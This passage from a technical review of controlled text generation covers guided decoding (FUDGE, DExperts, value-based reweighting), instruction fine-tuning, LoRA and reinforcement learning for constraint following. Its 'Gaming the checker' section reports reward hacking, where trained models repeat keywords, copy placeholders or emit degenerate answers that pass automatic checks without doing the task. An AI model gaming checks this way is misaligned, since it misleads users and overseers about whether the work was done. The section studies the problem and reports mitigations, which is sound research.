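| Fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.28 | – |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

FUDGE did best on all three tasks, though the size of the gain varied, and the couplet result is the clearest. Shakespeare's own second lines scored 0.45, but only because the checker rejected loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. FUDGE's verse was less fluent than GPT-2's unconstrained text, scoring 0.44 on an automatic measure of grammar, against 0.52. Yang and Klein also acknowledge that a hard mask could have succeeded every time, because a program can check metre and rhyme word by word. They used the task as a clean test of a method meant for constraints that no program can check in this way.

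On topics, FUDGE's lead over PPLM was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), but human readers saw a larger difference, judging 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic compared with 45% of PPLM's. A cruder form of weighted decoding, which added a constant to the logits of the listed words, tended to repeat those words and used fewer related words than the unmodified model did.

The gain in formality was small and often came only from better punctuation or capitalization, though some changes went further, as when "Ah, in my, in England, for example" became "Ah, in England, for example". The translations stayed as close to human reference translations as before. When Yang and Klein instead had a separate model rewrite the translations in a formal style, formality rose to 0.97, but the standard score for agreement with the references fell from 22.0 to 9.6 because the rewriting often lost the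 meaning.

These numbers are weak evidence of how FUDGE would compare with fine-tuning today. The fine-tuned models learned from GPT-2's own output, which is repetitive, and the training seems to have made the repetition worse. For topics, they were trained on one word at a time, and Yang and Klein averaged their predictions over the word list as a workaround. Modern instruction fine-tuning starts from a much better model and uses examples that follow the instruction.

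Results from this period also tend to be weaker when other researchers repeat the experiments. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested twelve systems for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, using the same data for all of them and scoring the output with several classifiers instead of one. Most systems did worse than their developers had reported. The twelve included PPLM but not FUDGE.

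### Adjusting the strength

If too many texts still fail, a developer can give the discriminator more weight, usually by multiplying its log-score by a constant λ, which raises the score to the power λ. In the "On Sundays I" example with the correct scores, λ = 2 raises the probability of "enjoy" from 0.46 to 0.82 and lowers that of "usually" from 0.41 to 0.16.

If the discriminator were exact, raising λ above 1 would only do harm. Every text already complies at λ = 1, and a larger λ changes the relative probabilities of the complying texts. The factors also no longer cancel over the whole text, so the result is neither the target distribution nor a simple variant of it. For this reason, Yang and Klein did not adjust λ in the couplet and translation tasks. But real discriminators make errors, and a larger λ can compensate for underconfident scores.

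In the topic experiment, stronger control made the text less predictable. The constant λ stands for the number of topic words required, but it also works as a strength setting. Raising it from 2 to 4 and then to 8 increased the number of related words per text from 0.49 to 0.59 and 0.76. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model and serves as a rough gauge of fluency, rose from 38.6 to 40.7 and 56.5. Most of that rise came with the second doubling.

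Later systems let developers tune the strength of the guidance. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), for example, describes a FUDGE-style decoder that lowers a token's probability in proportion to a clickbait score, with a weight the developer chooses.

### The scoring formula in the grammar study

Glandorf and colleagues changed FUDGE more thoroughly. Their decoder gives each candidate token s the score

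(1 − α) · logit(s) + α · max [g(s) − ḡ],

where g(s) is a discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the finished reply will contain a particular grammatical construction. The term ḡ is presumably the average estimate over the candidates, so that g(s) − ḡ is the gain from choosing s. The maximum runs over all the constructions that the reply should contain. At α = 0 the discriminators have no influence, and at α = 1 the base model has none, apart from deciding which tokens are candidates.

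The study used α = 0.95. Dividing the whole formula by 0.05 doesn't change which token scores highest, and it turns the score into

logit(s) + 19 · max [g(s) − ḡ].

A point of discriminator gain therefore counts 19 times as much as a point of logit. Under Bayes' rule the decoder would add the logarithm of g, with a weight of one. The two rules respond very differently to the same estimates:

| Change in the discriminator's estimate | Bayes' rule multiplies the token's odds by | The 2025 formula multiplies them by |
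|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 to 0.90 | 18 | about 10 million |

In the "On Sundays I" example, the formula scores "enjoy" far above the other candidates. "Enjoy" would still come first if the discriminator overrated "usually" at 0.60, and even if the base model gave "enjoy" a probability of only 0.001. The strong weighting protects against some discriminator errors, but it can also put a word into a sentence where it hardly fits.

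The decoder keeps only the 200 most probable tokens and also rejects any token to which the base model gives a probability below 0.001. The logits of two surviving candidates can therefore differ by at most 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Since 6.9/19 is about 0.36, a lead of 0.37 in the discriminator's estimate always outweighs the base model's preference. The base model thus mainly filters out implausible words, and the discriminator's estimates determine the choice among the rest whenever they differ clearly.

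If the discriminator's estimates for the candidate tokens hardly differ, the base model's probabilities determine the choice. This matters for rare constructions. While every estimate is close to zero, the formula gives little extra weight to a token that makes the construction ten times as likely as another does, whereas Bayes' rule would favour that token tenfold.

The formula also depends on the study's greedy decoding, which uses only the order of the scores. Sampling directly from the scores would have produced near-random text, because multiplying the logits by 0.05 has the same effect as setting the temperature to 20.

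Glandorf and colleagues take the maximum over constructions instead of adding log-probabilities, so the decoder works on one construction at a time. They chose this because most of their constructions occupy only a few words. Once a construction is present, its estimate is high for every candidate, so it gives no candidate an advantage, and the decoder moves on to the next construction. Taking the maximum avoids assuming that the constructions are independent, but the result no longer estimates the chance that the reply will meet all the constraints together.

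Glandorf and colleagues chose α through a tuning experiment. The share of constructions that appeared rose until α reached 0.99 and then levelled off, while reply quality fell steadily. They describe 0.99, a weighting of 99 to 1, as a compromise, but list 0.95 as the value in their main experiments.

### Learning from rewards

The 2025 formula has a justification of its own, although its authors do not give it. Mudgal and colleagues start from a reward, a number that says how good a finished reply is, and define the value V of a prefix as the average reward if the base model completes the text. They then ask which next-token probabilities q give the best compromise between a high value and a small change to the model. More precisely, they maximise

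λ · (average gain in V under q) − D(q‖p),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model's next-token distribution p. The unique solution gives each token v a probability proportional to

p(v | prefix) · exp(λ · V(prefix + v)).

If the reward is 1 for a text that complies and 0 for one that fails, V equals h. For a single constraint, the formula of Glandorf and colleagues ranks tokens exactly as this rule does with λ = 19. At that setting, the decoder accepts up to 0.19 nats of divergence at a given step for each percentage point added to the chance of compliance.

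Bayes' rule removes every token after which the text can no longer comply. The exponential rule multiplies such a token's probability by exp(0), which is 1, so sampling may still select it. However, the exponential rule can handle rewards that vary by degree, such as helpfulness.

Mudgal and colleagues also compared two ways of learning V. The first follows FUDGE and labels every prefix with the reward of the finished text. Those labels are noisy because the same prefix might have led to a very different ending. The second, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a prefix must equal the average value one token later. In the "On Sundays I" example, the correct score for the prefix is 0.195, the sum of the three products. CD-Q trains the scorer to satisfy this equation at every step and uses the actual reward only at the end of the text.

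When the reward was the length of a reply, the FUDGE-style scorer's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's. On a harder reward, which represented people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, both did poorly, picking the better of two replies about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Neither improved results much on this task when used token by token.

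Both worked better when they judged longer stretches of text. In this variant, the base model writes several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, and the decoder keeps the highest-scoring one before going on. For reply length, choosing among six continuations at a time with CD-Q did about as well as writing 50 complete replies and keeping the best. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it improved replies substantially but didn't do as well as choosing among complete replies. One likely reason longer stretches help is that an error in a single token's score matters less when the scorer has 32 new tokens to judge.

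In theory, V depends on the base model, since a different model would complete the same prefix differently. But a CD-Q scorer trained for one small model in Google's PaLM 2 family also worked on two others without retraining. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses a value function for the same kind of reweighting and, like FUDGE, scores only the base model's most probable candidates.

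### Estimating the future without a discriminator

A decoder can also evaluate a candidate token by having the model generate a few words after it. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) does this for constraints that require or forbid particular words. Suppose a sentence must contain "car", "drive" and "snow", and the model has generated "I drive my car during the". The base model assigns "summer" a higher probability than "winter", but when it continues from "winter", "snow" soon becomes probable, so the decoder chooses "winter".

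The method is a form of beam search, which extends several prefixes in parallel and keeps the most promising ones. Each candidate's score is the log-probability of the text so far plus a bonus, which depends on the highest probability that a missing word or phrase reaches at any point in the trial continuation. The method can use the single most probable continuation, a set found by a small separate beam search, or a random sample. Lu and colleagues also tried a "soft" version, which feeds the model a weighted blend of possible tokens at each step.

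They tested the method on CommonGen, a task in which a model must write a plausible sentence using a given set of words. An earlier version of their decoder, which did not look ahead, already made GPT-2 use 96.7% of the required words without any training for the task. Looking ahead raised this only to 97.1% and mainly improved quality, raising human ratings from 2.50 to 2.70 on a three-point scale. It lets the model choose earlier words that suit a required word, instead of forcing that word in at the end. Given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", an older constrained decoder wrote "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape", while the new one wrote "A dog running with a ball in its mouth".

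Trial continuations need no labelled data, and they show what the base model would write. But they cover only the next few tokens, and the method searches for a single high-scoring text rather than sampling from the target distribution. It also relies on constraints that are easy to recognise in a short fragment. For tone or toxicity, the decoder would need a classifier to judge each continuation.

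A large language model can serve as the future discriminator without further training. In *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) measured the probability that a model assigned, after a given prefix, to a description of the constraint, such as "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". They tested these estimates on pairs of texts in which one led to all the required words and the other did not. The models ranked complete sentences very accurately. Accuracy dropped sharply when the sentences were cut short so that the two texts in a pair differed only in the last word, but many open models still exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

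This is direct evidence of how hard a future discriminator's task is. Judging whether a finished sentence meets a constraint is easy by comparison, so high accuracy on complete texts is weak evidence of how well a classifier will steer generation.

A third approach looks ahead with a hidden Markov model, which is simpler than the language model. It treats a text as the product of a hidden state that changes from one token to the next according to fixed probabilities. A hidden Markov model writes poorly, but a program can efficiently add up the probabilities of all its possible continuations. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) trains one to imitate the language model and uses it to calculate the second factor in Bayes' rule, while the language model still supplies the first. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) combines a hidden Markov model with a neural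 network that reads the prefix. The combined model can compute, for instance, the chance that a keyword will appear or that the text will end within a given number of tokens.

The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, so the error comes from the difference between that model and the language model. The calculation also works only for some kinds of constraint. If an arbitrary neural network decided whether a text complies, the program would again have to generate every continuation and run the network on each one. TRACE therefore uses classifiers that assign a separate weight to each token.

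### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, avoided estimating a probability of compliance altogether. They trained two further language models, an "expert" on desirable text and an "anti-expert" on undesirable text, and compared their predictions. At each step, the decoder computes

base logit + α · (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit).

This is the same as multiplying the base model's probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the expert and the anti-expert give the token. The factor raises a token's weight if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does. It hardly affects words that are common in both kinds of text, such as "the". Wang and colleagues class this as contrastive decoding because it compares two predictions instead of using a score.

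DExperts is nevertheless closely related to FUDGE. Suppose the expert perfectly matched the base model's distribution over texts that comply with the constraint, and the anti-expert matched its distribution over texts that fail. By Bayes' rule, p⁺/p⁻ would then be proportional to h/(1 − h), the odds of compliance after the token. With α = 1, DExperts would multiply the token's base probability by these odds, whereas FUDGE multiplies it by h, the probability of compliance. The odds and the probability are nearly equal when compliance is unlikely, but the odds are much larger when it is likely. In the "On Sundays I" example, "enjoy" would get 0.88 instead of 0.46. The correspondence is only approximate because real experts are trained on other people's texts rather than the base model's own.

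Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly on toxicity. They trained both models on human-labelled online comments and had GPT-2 Large continue each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the continuations.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8 | 32.6 |
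| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4 | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 |

The expert performed poorly on its own, which shows that most of the improvement comes from contrasting it with the anti-expert. Non-toxic online comments have much in common with toxic ones, and subtracting the anti-expert cancels what they share. Even an anti-expert without a matching expert reduced the figure to 19.1%, though with a perplexity of 52.0. The effect was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, but only by 10 percentage points. This is partly because they compared single continuations, most of which were harmless, while the figures in the table count the worst of 25. DExperts was also among the twelve systems that Lorandi and Belz re-evaluated, so its original results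 should be treated with the same caution as PPLM's.

As with FUDGE, Liu and colleagues had to tune the steering strength, α. They set it to 2.0 for toxicity, after comparing the effects on toxicity and fluency, and to 3.2 for sentiment. When they steered towards positive sentiment, 94% of continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 50% for GPT-2. For prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, only 36% were positive. Reweighting works best when the base model already considers a suitable continuation plausible.

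The experts don't need to be as large as the model they steer. The smallest pair reduced toxicity slightly more than the largest, although the text was less fluent. The decoder also doesn't need access to the base model's weights. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, but reweighting those cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. The method can't be used with a service that returns only finished text, because it needs the token probabilities.

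## How does fine-tuning teach a model to obey constraints?

Fine-tuning trains a model on instructions paired with complete texts that obey them. A program can check these texts from beginning to end, whereas a future discriminator has to judge a text before it is finished. Fine-tuning needs a large supply of such pairs. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, produced millions without asking anyone to write them. Their method, InstructCTG, takes an existing text and generates an instruction that the text already obeys.

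### Turning ordinary text into instructions

One example starts from the sentence "The information was forwarded to Simpson's prosecutors, but it was ignored." A tagger, a program that labels nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, picks out the main words. The method keeps a random selection of them in dictionary form, here "Simpson", "ignore", "information" and "prosecutor". Another program suggests words that could replace them. Of these, "overlook" becomes a permitted alternative to "ignore", while "message" becomes a forbidden word, since the sentence doesn't contain it. A template then turns the list into an instruction to write something with these keywords and without "message". The model learns to produce the original sentence from this instruction.

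The same procedure works for any property that a program can detect in a finished text:

| Constraint | What the text must do | How the method detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Contain some words and avoid others | Tagger and word-substitution program |
| Syntax | Follow a given sequence of parts of speech or a given sentence structure | Tagger and parser |
| Meaning | Have a given topic or sentiment | Classifiers trained on labelled texts |
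| Style | Be formal, simple or inoffensive, for example | Classifiers trained on labelled texts |
| Length | Fall within a band of five words | Word count |

Zhou and colleagues took most of the sentences from C4, a large collection of web text. They made a million pairs for each of the five categories and another million that joined two to five constraints with "and". In half of the training examples, five demonstrations of the same constraint came before the instruction, so that the model would also learn to use examples in a prompt.

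The detector's mistakes end up in the training data, so if a classifier labels a sarcastic review as positive, the review becomes an example of praise. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only sentences that the sentiment classifier labelled with high confidence.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make each text as probable as possible given its instruction. For pairs of an instruction c and a text x, it minimises

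loss(θ) = − Σ ln p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ),

where the sum runs over every token xₜ of every training text.

Suppose the instruction requires "enjoy" followed by an "-ing" verb, and the training text is "On Sundays I enjoy cycling". Before fine-tuning, the model assigns the next word after "On Sundays I" a probability of 0.50 for "like", 0.10 for "enjoy" and 0.40 for "usually", as in the earlier example. The loss for "enjoy" is therefore −ln 0.10, or 2.30. The training algorithm uses the slope of this loss to adjust the logits. It raises the logit of "enjoy" in proportion to 0.90, which is one minus its probability, and lowers the logits of "like" and "usually" in proportion to their probabilities, 0.50 and 0.40.

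Training lowers the logit of "usually" even though "On Sundays I usually enjoy cycling" would also comply. The loss has no term for the constraint φ and measures only how well the model predicts this text, so the constraint affects training only through the choice of examples. Other training texts that contain "usually" raise its logit again, and the net effect depends on how common each wording is.

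We can work out what a perfectly trained model would do. Let d(x) be the frequency of text x in the collection, and s(c | x) the chance that the method attaches instruction c to it. By Bayes' rule, the model that minimises the loss over unlimited data gives text x a probability proportional to

d(x) · s(c | x).

If the detector is accurate, s is zero for every text that violates the constraint. If s is also constant across all texts that comply, the result is d(x) φ(x) divided by a constant. This is the target distribution with the training collection in place of the base model, so a model trained on web sentences would always comply, but its output would resemble web text.

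In practice, s varies between complying texts. Long sentences contain many nouns and verbs, so an instruction that lists a single keyword will usually come from a short sentence. The model then learns to give short answers to such instructions, although they don't mention length. It can also learn any other feature that the examples share. In the FUDGE experiments, for example, the fine-tuned baseline picked up the repetitiveness of GPT-2's own text.

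Real training also stops short of perfect compliance, partly because the loss gives little weight to rare violations. If a 200-token text must avoid the letter "e", a model that chooses an allowed token 99% of the time will finish without a violation only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9% per token, it will succeed 82% of the time. Yet this improvement lowers the loss by only 0.009 per token, which is small compared with the gains from predicting ordinary words better.

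During fine-tuning, the model trains on prefixes from the example texts and never on text it generated, so it does not learn to recover when its own output starts badly. When it later generates text, an ordinary decoding rule picks tokens from the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and no program checks whether the output obeys the constraint.

### Results against decoding methods

Zhou and colleagues trained T0, a model with 11 billion weights that had already learned many tasks phrased as instructions. They compared it with an earlier version of the NeuroLogic decoder, which searches for texts with given keywords, and with COLD and Diffusion-LM, two slower systems that handle more kinds of constraint. COLD repeatedly adjusts a draft to raise its score on the constraints, and Diffusion-LM gradually turns random noise into text under similar guidance. They also compared it with models fine-tuned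 separately for each type of constraint, without worded instructions.

| Method | Keywords (%) | Syntax (%) | Meaning (%) | Style (%) | Perplexity of keyword texts | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 97.9 | – | – | – | 21.8 | 4.8 |
| COLD | 95.1 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| Diffusion-LM | 94.3 | 88.6 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 33.2 | 48.3 |
| Separate fine-tuning | 95.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 87.6 | 16.7 | 1.0 |
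| InstructCTG | 97.5 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 90.6 | 12.6 | 1.1 |

InstructCTG roughly matched the best decoder on keywords and syntax and beat both slower systems on meaning and style, while writing the most predictable text. Its speed advantage is the most reliable result because it uses ordinary decoding. The satisfaction rates are harder to interpret. The syntax column scores partial matches, so 88.3% is not the share of sentences with the right structure. For meaning and style, the same type of classifier labelled the training data and scored the output, so the scoring may miss errors that were already in the labels. COLD also ran on a different base model, GPT-J.

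In another test, the model had to paraphrase a question using given keywords. NeuroLogic met 96.5% of these constraints but reduced the overlap with human paraphrases from 51.7 to 48.5. InstructCTG met 96.1% and reached an overlap of 57.4, probably because the trained model receives the keywords before it starts writing and can build a sentence around them.

Zhou and colleagues tested InstructCTG on political slant and two styles, humour and politeness, all of which they had left out of its training. With a description and five examples in the prompt, it scored 83.4% on slant and 87.3% on the two styles. Models trained directly on these constraints scored only slightly higher, at 84.7% and 88.1%. Without the examples, InstructCTG's scores fell to 79.8% and 83.1%. When the training used bare constraint labels instead of worded instructions, they fell to 67.7% and 65.1%. The wording apparently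 lets the model use what it has already learned about words such as "polite".

The result was similar for length. A version trained on every category except length met 82% of length constraints without examples and 88% with them, compared with 65% for the original T0. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because T0 was much weaker than current chat models, which follow many such instructions without extra training.

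### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new constraint could require another complete copy of the model. Most practitioners use a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced under the name low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds a trainable correction:

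W′ = W + (α/r) · BA.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer chooses a small rank r, and the constant α scales the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 16, A and B together have only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts A and B to minimise the same loss as full fine-tuning.

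For GPT-3, this reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a developer can add the correction to W permanently, so generation takes no longer than before, or keep it separate and swap it for another.

LoRA can express fewer changes than full fine-tuning, but this seldom matters for a narrow task. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that the two methods performed equally well on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded what the correction could store. In some tests, it also did worse when each training step used a large batch of examples, whatever the rank. To match full fine-tuning, LoRA needed a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times as high and corrections throughout the network, not only in the attention matrices.

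Poor settings can therefore make LoRA look worse than it is. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a classifier of unsafe prompts initially scored about two points lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. After the researchers tuned both learning rates, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. However, *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that LoRA often does worse than full fine-tuning on mixed data or a series of different tasks. One possible cause is that the trained corrections use far fewer dimensions than their rank allows.

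According to research reviewed in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA tends to change a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning, which fits the examples more closely. The smaller change may limit how many incidental features the model copies, but LoRA still learns from the same examples and doesn't check the model's output during generation.

### Rewarding compliance

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts instead of showing it a text to imitate. Early versions used a second model, trained on people's preferences, to supply the reward, while a 2024 variant uses a program that checks the answer. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) applies this variant to constraints such as those in IFEval and introduces IFBench, the test of unfamiliar constraints,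 to measure the results.

They took ordinary requests and added up to six constraints to each, drawn from the 25 types in IFEval and 29 new ones, while avoiding contradictory combinations. The model wrote 16 answers to each request, and programs scored each answer by the constraints it met. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer's score with the group's average. If a request has one constraint and 4 of the 16 answers meet it, the average reward is 0.25, so a successful answer is 0.75 above the average and a failed one is 0.25 below. GRPO makes every token in the successful answers more probable and every token in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. Some versions also rescale the differences.

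Reinforcement learning favours any wording that passes the check, whereas imitation lowers the probability of every alternative to the example text, including alternatives that comply. Reinforcement learning also uses failures as well as successes, and the model practises on prefixes that it wrote itself. But a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information about a whole answer, while an example text gives information about every token. Thinking Machines Lab found that, for this reason, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The LoRA correction had three million weights to store what the model learned from about 320,000 pass-or-fail results.

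The model must also succeed occasionally before it can improve. If every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing. At the 0.23% rate at which Gemma-2B used "amazing" unprompted, only 3.6% of groups of 16 answers would contain a success. Stating the constraint in the prompt makes success more likely, so reinforcement learning depends on prompting to get started.

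In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) selected instructions that a model could follow sometimes but not always. Training on these raised the IFEval score of their 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 72.6% to 83.7%. Without the difficulty filter, the final score was 4.6 points lower. They also tried imitation on the same instructions, having the model write 64 answers to each and fine-tuning it on those that passed, but this left its score at 72.1%. They attribute this to a shortage of usable examples, since only 40% of the instructions produced one. Training on pairs of passing and failing answers gave 71.5%, so the lack of failing answers in the imitation data can't be the whole explanation.

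Pyatkin and colleagues made a similar comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. With the same starting model and prompts, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and the one trained with DPO scored 79.7%. The difference was much smaller on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench, where reinforcement learning scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%.

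### Constraints outside the training data

In their main experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B on a larger mixture of constraints and got bigger gains on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B is an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and they started from a version already trained on instructions and preferences.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
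| IFBench, all constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, formats | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, counts | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench, choice of words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

Because none of the IFBench constraints appeared in training, the model must have learned something more general than how to satisfy a fixed list. But it still failed more than half of them, compared with 8% of the constraints it was trained on.

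Varied training helped the model generalise. Training with up to five or six constraints per request worked better than with three or fewer, although IFBench never combines more than two. The model did worse when the numbers in the training constraints came from a different range than those in the test, for example when the maximum number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. A training range that included the test values and extended beyond them worked at least as well as a matching one. Models that reasoned before answering also generalised better. Llama 3.1 8B, trained this way without the earlier instruction training, reached 54.1% on IFBench.

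Judging many constraints, such as a particular tone, requires a language model. *VerIF* (2025) describes a system that uses both programs and a language model to reward the model being trained. Training on five kinds of constraint improved the model's performance on most of the other kinds in IFEval, but not on those requiring a certain language or certain opening and closing words. Without the language-model judge, the model's score on CFBench, a broader test of constraints, fell from 72% to 59%.

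Gains on constraints that a program can check don't necessarily extend to instructions in general. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five small models with the program-based reward and tested them on broader requirements, including the quality of the content. The trained models beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Mao and Chen point out that existing training methods apply constraints to the whole response, and that nobody knows whether the resulting skills transfer to nested instructions, which constrain parts of it.

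### Gaming the checker

A model can earn the reward without doing what the user wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a prompt that posed a word problem about the best price for flowers and required several unrelated keywords and at least 972 words. Their trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem. Reward hacking also occurs outside instruction following. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but often just listed the label of each example.

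Guo and colleagues measured the tendency with trap instructions designed to elicit such shortcuts. One requires a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" as a placeholder. A model that copies the placeholder passes a check for brackets without writing a title. Other shortcuts were empty list entries, copied section markers and repeated letters or words. When only programs supplied the reward, the model took a shortcut on up to 66% of the traps. Adding a language model that checked whether each answer fulfilled the purpose of the request cut the rate to 7.6% in the full system.

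Even leading models sometimes write a poor answer that meets the constraint. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, and it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Judges rated this answer 2.0 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.3 for its answer without the constraint. Across the leading models they tested, those that met more IFBench constraints tended to write worse answers. IFBench scores, including Grok 4.3's, measure only whether an answer meets the constraints.

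Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. As in the target distribution, a good answer must satisfy the constraint and also be probable as an answer to the request alone. The program's reward covers only the first of these. Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

(average reward) − β · D(q‖p),

where q is the trained model and p is the original. The ideal solution gives each text a probability proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is its reward. This is the exponential rule from guided decoding, applied to whole texts. If the reward is 1 for compliance and 0 for failure, the solution approaches the target distribution as β gets closer to zero. But the incentive to stay close to the original model also gets weaker. When β is exactly zero, every model that always complies is equally good, however useless its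 answers.

A larger penalty didn't solve the problem. With β at 0.05, a small Qwen3 model kept its original quality but met only 23.0% of the constraints, up from 22.2%. Yoon and colleagues then added the missing factor to the reward, but simply rewarding probable answers produced long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Their method, CALIF, uses two answers that the model wrote before training, one with the constraint in the prompt and one without. It measures how probable each is, per token, as a response to the request alone. A new answer gets a bonus if it complies at least partly and its probability lies between these two values. If it is more probable than the unconstrained answer, it gets no bonus.

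| Reward for training Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench constraints met (%) | Answer quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Program's check | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Check plus probability of the answer | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five models, the program's check alone raised the satisfaction rate from 27.0% to 44.9% but reduced quality from 4.5 to 3.0. CALIF kept quality at 4.6 but raised the satisfaction rate to only 34.6%, less than half the gain from the check alone. Pyatkin and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they added a second reward from a model of human preferences. With both rewards, Tülu scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, compared with 33.5 originally and 21.3 with the program's check alone. But it scored only 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% with the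 check alone.

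## Which method meets the constraint most often?

Two studies that directly compared prompting and guided decoding found opposite results. On a grammar task, a chatbot met the most constraints with guided decoding, fewer with fine-tuning, and the fewest with a prompt alone. In tests of tone, topic and word count, a plain instruction usually did better than guided decoding. The results probably differ because the grammar study added guided decoding to an instruction, while the other study appears to have used it instead of one.

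### The grammar experiment

Glandorf and colleagues gave a chatbot four turns of an existing conversation and had it write the next one. In the prompt, they listed one to six grammatical constructions, with a description and a level for each, and told the chatbot to use them all. The constructions came from a set of 29 covering negation, superlatives and "would", at levels from A1 (beginner) to C1 (advanced). They kept the test conversations separate from the fine-tuning data.

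The researchers tested prompting alone on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B Instruct. To fine-tune Llama, they searched three other dialogue collections for turns containing a target construction and paired each turn with the prompt that would have requested it, using at most 500 examples per construction. Guided decoding applied the heavily weighted discriminators to the original Llama, and the hybrid method applied them to the fine-tuned version.

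Each method produced one reply to each of the 1,322 test cases, using greedy decoding. The table gives the share of requested constructions that appeared in the replies. The last column averages the other five, giving each list length equal weight.

| Method | 1 requested (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | 4 (%) | 6 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 56.0 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 30.2 | 38.6 |
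| Llama 3, prompted | 60.8 | 47.5 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 69.3 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 45.0 | 41.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3, guided | 77.9 | 61.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 53.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3, hybrid | 86.7 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 63.7 |

Requesting more constructions lowered the share that appeared in a reply, but not the number. When the prompt requested six, the guided model used 3.2 on average and the prompted Llama used 1.9, so few replies can have contained all six. If each construction had an independent 53.8% chance of appearing, the guided model would have used all six in 2.4% of its replies.

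Guided decoding beat prompting by 13 to 17 points on lists of one to four constructions and by 21.5 points on lists of six. Its scoring formula may help with long lists because, once one construction is present, the formula shifts its weight to those still missing.

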